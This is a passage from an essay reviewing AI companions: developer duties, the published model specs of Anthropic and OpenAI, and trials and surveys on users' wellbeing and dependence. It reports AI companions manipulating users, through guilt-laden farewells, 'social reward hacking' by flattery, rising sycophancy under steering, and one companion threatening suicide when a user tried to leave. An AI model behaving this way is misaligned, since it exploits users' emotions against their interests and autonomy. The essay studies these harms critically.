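Lange proposes three principles to make up for the missing answerability, but admits they can do so only in part. One, "commitment calibration", means a developer should not let its product say "I'll always be here for you" unless the company will stand behind those words. Another, "policy guardrails", would have the developer keep its commercial interests separate from its decisions about revisions. Lange suggests independent review of updates that affect established relationships, compulsory notice, and limits on making money from intimate disclosures.

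"Continuity assurance" applies to developers whose products imply that the relationship will last. If they cannot guarantee it will, they should warn users before changing a companion's personality, give them time to opt out, let them take their history elsewhere, and help them if the service closes. Manzini and colleagues had already asked developers to reduce the harm of a closure. Lange extends the duty to services that stay open but change. The right to opt out would need an exception for safety fixes. Without one, some users could have kept the flattering version of GPT-4o.

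Lange exempts a companion that the user runs and controls on her own machine, since no outsider can revise it. With such a companion, Replika's users would have avoided the February update. But it still cannot make commitments, so it fits his definition of normative hollowing as well as Replika does. The hollowness must then come partly from what the AI is, which he wanted to leave out of the argument. Self-hosting also means that no company is responsible for noticing when something goes wrong, and the retired man may need a company to do that.

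### What developers have put in writing

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) describes how the company wants its models to behave. Anthropic wants Claude's helpfulness to come from "deep and genuine care for users' overall flourishing". It therefore assigns care to the model itself, whereas Manzini and colleagues assign it to the developer. Anthropic also wants Claude not to flatter people, or encourage them to use or rely on it excessively when this is not in their genuine interest.

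Anthropic accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn how to write it. If a person relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Anthropic wants Claude to be "engaging" only in the way a trusted friend is. People return to such a friend because the friend adds something to their lives, not because they feel compelled to. This test of what a person would endorse relies on something like the ideal preferences that Manzini and colleagues discuss, and it has the same weakness, because Claude has to guess what the retired man would endorse.

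In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting "real-world ties" to the Model Spec, the document that sets out its intentions for its models. By OpenAI's summary, the section discourages language or behaviour that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance on the assistant, even if someone sees the assistant as a kind of companion. It is a "root" rule, which neither users nor the businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override, according to OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), so a business selling a companion could not simply instruct the model to encourage emotional reliance. For teenagers, OpenAI added in December 2025 that AI "cannot replace real-world care", and in August 2026 it clarified which relational interactions are appropriate for them.

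OpenAI seems stricter than Anthropic about emotional reliance. Anthropic would let the man rely on Claude in the evenings if he would endorse this on reflection, whereas OpenAI wants its assistant not to encourage him to rely on it at all.

These passages all concern how the assistant behaves, while Lange worries about how the company behaves. OpenAI's release notes show how much notice it has given before removing some models. On 29 January 2026 it announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, which gave anyone attached to that model fifteen days. In May it gave thirty days' notice for GPT-4.5 and ninety for o3. The longer periods are an improvement, but OpenAI chose them and can change them.

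### Care-washing

Emmer De Albuquerque Green, Macaskill and Steffeney warned of "care-washing" in *AI companies are adopting 'care language'*, a July 2026 post on the blog of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI. The term describes companies using words like wellbeing and dignity to disguise self-serving conduct. They cite Anthropic's constitution and an OpenAI policy paper that recommends care work, among other jobs, for displaced workers. They point out that companies gain when people keep talking and hand over personal data, while caring for users often means discouraging use. They also fear that people will expect less of care once they accept that software can provide it, and that human carers will get even fewer resources because AI looks like a solution to the carers' problems.

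The three authors do not show that Anthropic or OpenAI has broken its own rules. They also have a stake in the remedy, since the Institute and FamTech.org, which Steffeney runs, are drawing up standards for AI in caregiving. But publishing a rule is easy, and it is reasonable to be suspicious of a company until it follows the rule to its own disadvantage.

The best evidence would be a decision of that kind, such as keeping a change because it left people better off, even though it made them use the assistant less. Outsiders would also need figures, such as how many users find it hard to stop using the assistant and whether that number rises after an update.

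The companies' own tests help only in part. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's tests of how well models follow the Spec, and OpenAI conceded in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully reflect it. Anthropic has published results on sycophancy and on how Claude handles conversations about self-harm. Such results describe the model, so they cannot show whether the retired man has become dependent after two years. He would also need somewhere to complain, and somebody outside the company with the power to penalise it for ignoring him. Emmer De Albuquerque Green and colleagues similarly call for minimum standards, independent oversight and enforceable accountability.

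### Civic AI

Green has also worked with Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, on Civic AI, an approach that is based on Tronto's work and takes control away from the company. The Institute for Ethics in AI's *Civic AI and the 6-Pack of Care* lists six principles: attentiveness, responsibility, competence, responsiveness, solidarity and symbiosis. The Institute's mission page, *Civic AI*, matches the first five to Tronto's phases, from "caring about" to "caring with". The added principle, symbiosis, means that AI should be a shared good "of, by, and for" communities, with a sense of "enoughness" in place of the drive to extract as much as possible.

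Manzini and colleagues turn Tronto's qualities into duties for a company that stays in charge. Tang and Green would give communities much more of the control, and one of their precedents is vTaiwan, a platform for participatory democracy. A housing association, for example, might run the retired man's assistant and give him a vote on any change to it. This would solve part of Lange's problem. The association could still rewrite the assistant from outside the conversation, but it would have to answer to its members, including him. But a majority could vote to end the evening conversations that only he values. The Institute describes Civic AI as an invitation, not a finished framework, and it would need a rule to protect people in his position.

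Green's two projects seem to conflict over whether AI can care. In the blog post, she and her co-authors write that AI systems "do not care in the human sense", but under the Civic AI principles, AI should "care about" people's needs. The two are compatible if "care" refers to the feeling in the blog post and to the work in the Civic AI principles. The principle of responsibility is still a difficulty, because the Institute wants AI systems to take on some of the responsibility. An assistant has no more to lose under a community's control than under a company's, so the community's members would have to take on that responsibility themselves.

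## What do studies show about wellbeing and dependence?

Whoever is responsible for an assistant, whether a company or a housing association, needs to know how it affects the people who use it. Asking them is the easiest way to find out, but the high rating the retired man would probably give his assistant is weak evidence that it does him good, as Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues (2025) explain in *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment*.

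A long relationship with an AI assistant can change both what a person wants and how they rate the assistant. Developers who train an AI to do what people want usually treat those wants as fixed and use people's feedback to correct the AI's mistakes. Suppose a man rates his assistant six out of ten in January and nine in December. The assistant may have become better at meeting his needs, or he may have come to expect less from people and more from software. The rating would be the same either way. Asking what he would endorse on reflection only partly solves this, because the year with the assistant has also shaped his judgment.

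Kirk and colleagues therefore call for "socioaffective alignment", which means judging an AI system within the social and psychological system it forms with its user, where each influences the other. They call the main danger "social reward hacking". Reward hacking happens when an AI earns a high score in a way nobody intended, like a cleaning robot that knocks over vases to have more mess to clean. In the social version, which can happen without anybody planning it, the AI uses cues such as flattery to change what a user wants, raising its ratings or prolonging conversations while harming the user's long-term wellbeing.

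Good evidence therefore needs a comparison group, and questions about people's lives as well as about the AI.

### The steering trials

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, examined both wellbeing and dependence in two trials with 3,534 UK adults. They studied relationship-seeking AI, meaning a model that shows human-like traits, such as humour and simulated emotion, and acts to build a bond with the user.

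To vary this behaviour, the researchers used a "steering vector", a list of numbers that they added to the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B, an open-weight language model. Steering replaces the model's activity *h* at one layer with *h* + λ*v*, where *v* is the vector. When λ is 0, the model behaves as usual. At +1 it is at its warmest and most personal, and at −1 it is cold and formal. The researchers found *v* by training on thousands of pairs of replies, one that sought a relationship and one that avoided it, until adding *v* made the relationship-seeking replies more likely and subtracting it made the others more likely. They used a vector because users can persuade a model to abandon written instructions, though instructions would have been simpler. When simulated users asked for a different manner, models following written instructions shifted by about four points on a ten-point scale,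 while the steered model shifted by less than a quarter of a point.

In the larger trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person one of five values of λ, either emotional topics or debates about UK policy, and a model with or without memory of earlier conversations. In the other trial, 1,506 people had a single session and answered questions again about a month later. Only differences between groups within a trial are causal, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to one trial or the other.

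The table compares relationship-seeking models (λ above 0) with relationship-avoiding ones (λ below 0) in the four-week trial. Points are on 0–100 scales, and SD stands for standard deviation.

| Outcome | Difference | Value it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 points | Benefit, as enjoyment |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 points | Benefit, as enjoyment |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 points (no clear effect) | Benefit |
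| Sadness when the week's conversations ended | +6.0 points | Autonomy |
| Reliance on the AI | +2.7 points | Autonomy |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 points | Autonomy |
| Emotional health after four weeks | 0.00 SD (no clear effect) | Benefit |
| Social health after four weeks | +0.04 SD (no clear effect) | Benefit, flourishing |

Relationship-seeking models led in engagement by 11 points in the first session, but the lead shrank over time. Their ratings fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of relationship-avoiding models rose by 0.19. At those rates, the lead was about 4 points by session 20. If both trends had continued, the relationship-avoiding models would have moved ahead in the seventh week, though nobody measured that far. A developer that chooses between models on first impressions will overestimate how engaging people find the relationship-seeking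 one a month later.

Attachment, however, grew during the trial. Psychologists distinguish "liking", the pleasure an experience gives, from "wanting", the drive to seek it again. The two usually rise and fall together, but a smoker can crave cigarettes she no longer enjoys. In the trial, sadness at the end of each week's conversations grew by 1.9 points a week across all groups, and faster with relationship-seeking models, while people felt less and less understood. Novelty also wears off between friends, but a growing sense of being understood usually makes up for it.

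Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model. The study, which paid £12 an hour and which 93% of them said they had enjoyed, was also ending, so some of the sadness may have had little to do with the AI. But the end of the study cannot easily explain why people with relationship-seeking models were sadder than the others, since everyone was paid the same.

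Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by how their liking and wanting changed. Both rose in 45% of people, as one would expect of a rewarding activity. In 23%, wanting rose while liking fell, which the researchers treat as a sign that dependency is forming. They estimate that one more person falls into this group for every 23 who get a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, or for every 11 if the conversations are also emotional. The group is defined by the direction of change, so its members were not necessarily clinically dependent.

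Appeal and attachment increased with warmth only up to a λ of about 0.5 and were lower at 1, perhaps because people found the most effusive version unsettling. The median model released in 2025 behaved like Llama at a λ of 0.28, which is below that peak, and models had been getting warmer since 2023, so further warming could still increase attachment.

The health results come from standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in emotional health between people who used warm AI and those who used cold AI ran from −0.05 to +0.05 SD, which makes even a modest average difference unlikely. This comparison does not show how either affects people compared with no AI. People who discussed emotional topics ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. A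 comparison with the single-session trial suggests that the policy group improved while the emotional group did not change. If so, the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a harm, but that comparison does not establish causation.

These trials used one model, far smaller than the leading ones, and the researchers set how often people talked to it and gave them a menu of topics. Nearly all the outcomes were self-reported. The main exception was whether participants chose to say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took some time. About 44% did, but on average the rate was no higher for relationship-seeking models. The steering also made the model more sycophantic. Its sycophancy score rose from 37% to 89% over a slightly wider range of λ than the trials used, so the results cannot separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

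### Turning to AI instead of people

The retired man wanted help with his prescriptions, not a companion. In *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) argue that emotional support from AI usually begins this way. For example, someone asks for help with a tense email and ends up venting about the colleague. The survey that opened the steering trial is consistent with this. A third of participants had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, far more often with general-purpose assistants than with companion apps.

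Shi and colleagues think these encounters affect whether people next turn to a human or an AI. Their main evidence is a randomised trial that Fang and other colleagues first reported in 2025, in collaboration with OpenAI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for five minutes a day. Among those with personal topics, the preference for discussing personal issues with a human fell by 10.3%, and the preference for AI rose by 11.6%. With open-ended topics, the changes were 5.4% and 9.5%. Both preferences barely changed among those with non-personal topics, so the content of the conversations seems to matter more than use alone.

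This shift matters for flourishing, because people build relationships partly by confiding in one another, and for autonomy, if it narrows the choices someone feels able to make. But only participants' stated preferences were measured, not how often they called other people. Some participants may also have underrated AI at the start and sensibly changed their minds. The measurement problem arises again here, because stated preferences can't show whether participants corrected a mistake or came to feel they had fewer choices.

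Shi and colleagues want assistants to tell users when a conversation has turned from a task to emotional support, and want regulators to cap how much an assistant remembers between emotional conversations. The steering trials give little support for the cap, because memory had mostly no detectable effect and people thought relationship-seeking models were more personalised even when those models remembered nothing.

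### Disclosure and wellbeing

In *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,131 Americans who already used Character.AI by choice. Character.AI is a companion app on which people talk to invented characters. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the work in August 2026. Only 12% of users gave companionship as their main reason for using the app, but 51% described their favourite chatbot in words like "friend" or "partner". The researchers also collected chat histories from 237 of these users.

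People who used chatbots more intensively reported higher wellbeing on two of the study's three measures, but people who used them for companionship reported lower wellbeing on all three. Among those who named companionship as their main purpose, the link with lower wellbeing was stronger for people who disclosed more about themselves. This last result did not hold when the researchers identified companionship use from people's descriptions of their chatbots, so it depends on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main purpose in the survey.

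All of these findings are correlational. Unhappy people may look for companionship from a chatbot and have more to confide when they find it. This is plausible, since 18% of the high-disclosure conversations involved suicidal thoughts. Stanford HAI's headline, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), implies more about causation than a single survey can support. The survey found that people with few close friends and relatives were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but it gives no sign that doing so made up for the missing relationships. This is a reason to doubt that lonely people benefit most from companion apps.

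### Companions that resist goodbyes

Studies of how apps respond when users try to leave provide more direct evidence on autonomy. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) audited six companion apps, including Replika and Character.AI. GPT-4o simulated the users, chatting with each app for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. In 37% of 1,200 farewells, the app answered with one of six manipulative tactics, such as guilt ("You're leaving already?") or a hint that it had a selfie to show.

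The figure applies only to farewells, not to all conversations. In three sets of real chats, people said goodbye in only 12% to 23% of conversations, though more often in long ones. The people who give an app the chance to respond to a goodbye are therefore often those who have talked to it the most.

De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 3,300 American adults in controlled chats. Manipulative farewells increased engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, an example of wanting without liking. The tactics also made people more inclined to quit the app and criticise it to others, so a company that uses them may lose customers later. Harvard VPAL's summary of the research, *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), adds that curiosity had less effect on people who noticed the manipulation.

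For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions, 13 of whom also shared parts of their chats. One woman decided to delete Replika after an exam, but its farewell made her doubt the decision. Another used up her free messages quarrelling with her companion and then had to pay to make up with him. When a man told his companion on ChatGPT that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. In the worst case reported, a Character.AI companion threatened suicide when a woman tried to end the relationship.

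The interviews covered sixteen people, some of whom had already posted about their experiences online, so they cannot establish how common these experiences are. They also cannot establish that a company planned them. Another user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a figure in a book. Chen and Hiniker describe the companions as "designed" to hold on to people, which goes further than their evidence. But developers have a duty to test for emotional dependence and reduce it even if they did not intend it, and a companion's threat of suicide is easy to test for.

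De Freitas (2026) argues in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* that such messages work on the user's wish to give care as well as the wish to receive it, which the four values do not anticipate. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants swore to her AI companion every morning that she really loved it, because it kept asking. In Noddings's terms, she had become the one-caring. Care ethicists have long worried about people who exploit a carer's goodwill, and here a company can profit from goodwill towards a character that has no needs. De Freitas predicts that people who feel responsible for an AI will have less care left for other people, but nobody has tested this.

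### Evidence of benefit

Companion apps also do some good. De Freitas reviews experiments, several of them his own, in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube or writing a journal, and about as much as talking to a human stranger. Feeling heard accounted for most of the effect. The relief recurred daily over a week but did not build up. In a six-week study, students given a wellness companion reported better wellbeing and felt more connected to their university than students without one. In a survey of Replika users, 3% said the app had helped prevent them from taking their own lives. The survey had no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would otherwise have died, but it would be wrong to ignore the result.

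This is compatible with the steering trials, where relationship-seeking models also improved people's mood straight after a conversation, by 2.5 points more than relationship-avoiding ones, and the advantage faded over the month. The results on health differ partly because the studies compare AI companions with different alternatives. An AI companion can be better for a lonely student than nothing, even though a warm one is no better than a cold one. In another study that De Freitas reviews, daily texting with a randomly chosen human peer reduced loneliness more than daily texting with a chatbot, although the human pairs had met briefly beforehand. In terms of benefit, then, an evening with the assistant may well help the retired man, but an evening with his daughter would probably help him more, though this matters less on nights when she cannot come.

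### Attachment and addiction

Researchers disagree about what to call these bonds. In attachment theory, which began with infants and their carers, attachment has four signs: wanting to stay close to someone, turning to them in distress, grieving at separation, and using them as a "secure base" from which to explore. De Freitas finds all four among users of AI companions. Replika users, for example, expected to mourn their companion more than any other technology they were asked about. They expected to mourn only a pet more. This matters for care ethics because it indicates how much a developer can hurt people by changing or closing a service.

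*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review in *Addictive Behaviors Reports* by Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and their colleagues. They examined 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found meaningful bonds, but no proof of true attachment or of a distinct behavioural addiction. They point out that relying on a chatbot for reassurance is not a disorder, and that use is problematic when people lose control of it, let it crowd out other things, or continue despite real harm. Their set of studies was small and not exhaustive, and their original search records had not survived.

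The two sides disagree less than they appear to. De Freitas concedes that the evidence for a secure base is the weakest of the four features of attachment, and without it the case for full attachment is incomplete. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) do use the word "addiction" in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, where they distinguish addiction to escapist role-play, to pseudosocial companions and to "epistemic rabbit holes". Their typology can describe people who say they are struggling without establishing a new disorder.

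An addiction diagnosis matters little for judging a person's relationship with an AI assistant. The retired man could be emotionally dependent on his assistant, in Manzini and colleagues' sense, without being addicted. The review is a good reason not to treat him as ill.

### Effects over years

He has used his assistant for two years, but the trials lasted about a month. A few observational studies cover longer periods. PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness study finds* describes one in which loneliness seemed to lead people to use chatbots, which then seemed to make them lonelier. However, greater use did not predict a later fall in social connection. The researchers called their analyses exploratory and urged caution.

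A study led by Aalto University and covering two years found that seeking emotional support from an AI companion can pull people away from important human relationships, according to HIIT's *AI companions can comfort lonely users but may deepen distress over time*. The researchers combined users' own accounts with quasi-experiments on social media data, which compare groups that were not randomly assigned. Talayeh Aledavood, one of the researchers, stresses in Aalto University's piece of the same title that the effects depend heavily on context.

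Distress and loneliness matter for flourishing, but so does personal growth, which none of these studies measures over years. To measure growth, researchers would have to ask someone like the retired man what he wanted from the next few years, then ask him, and perhaps his daughter, years later how much of it had happened.
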